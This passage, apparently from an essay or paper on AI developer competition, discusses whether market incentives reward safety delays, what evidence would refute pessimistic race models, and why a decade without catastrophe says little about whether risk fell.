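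Buyers will probably pay almost nothing for a lower risk of catastrophe, and a developer with a close rival probably won't delay a much stronger model for long on its own. It will probably prefer safety work that also improves the product or doesn't delay its release. Trout argues that leading developers already neglect the forward-looking research needed to understand catastrophic risks, and cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities.

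If a leading developer held back a much stronger model for six months on safety grounds while its rivals released theirs, and it kept its customers and investors, a better product or a loyal founder could explain that one case. Several such cases would refute the prediction that developers lose customers and investors by delaying. If the leading developers all slowed down without a binding rule, and kept to the slower pace even when one of them could have pulled ahead, the more pessimistic race models would be wrong. That would support Fudenberg and Koh, but it would not show that customers had paid for the restraint.

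A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that AI developers had reduced the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year, there would still be an 82% chance of avoiding one for ten years. If careful developers had cut the risk to 0.2% a year, that chance would be 98%, so someone who saw only ten years without a catastrophe could hardly tell which risk level was the true one.
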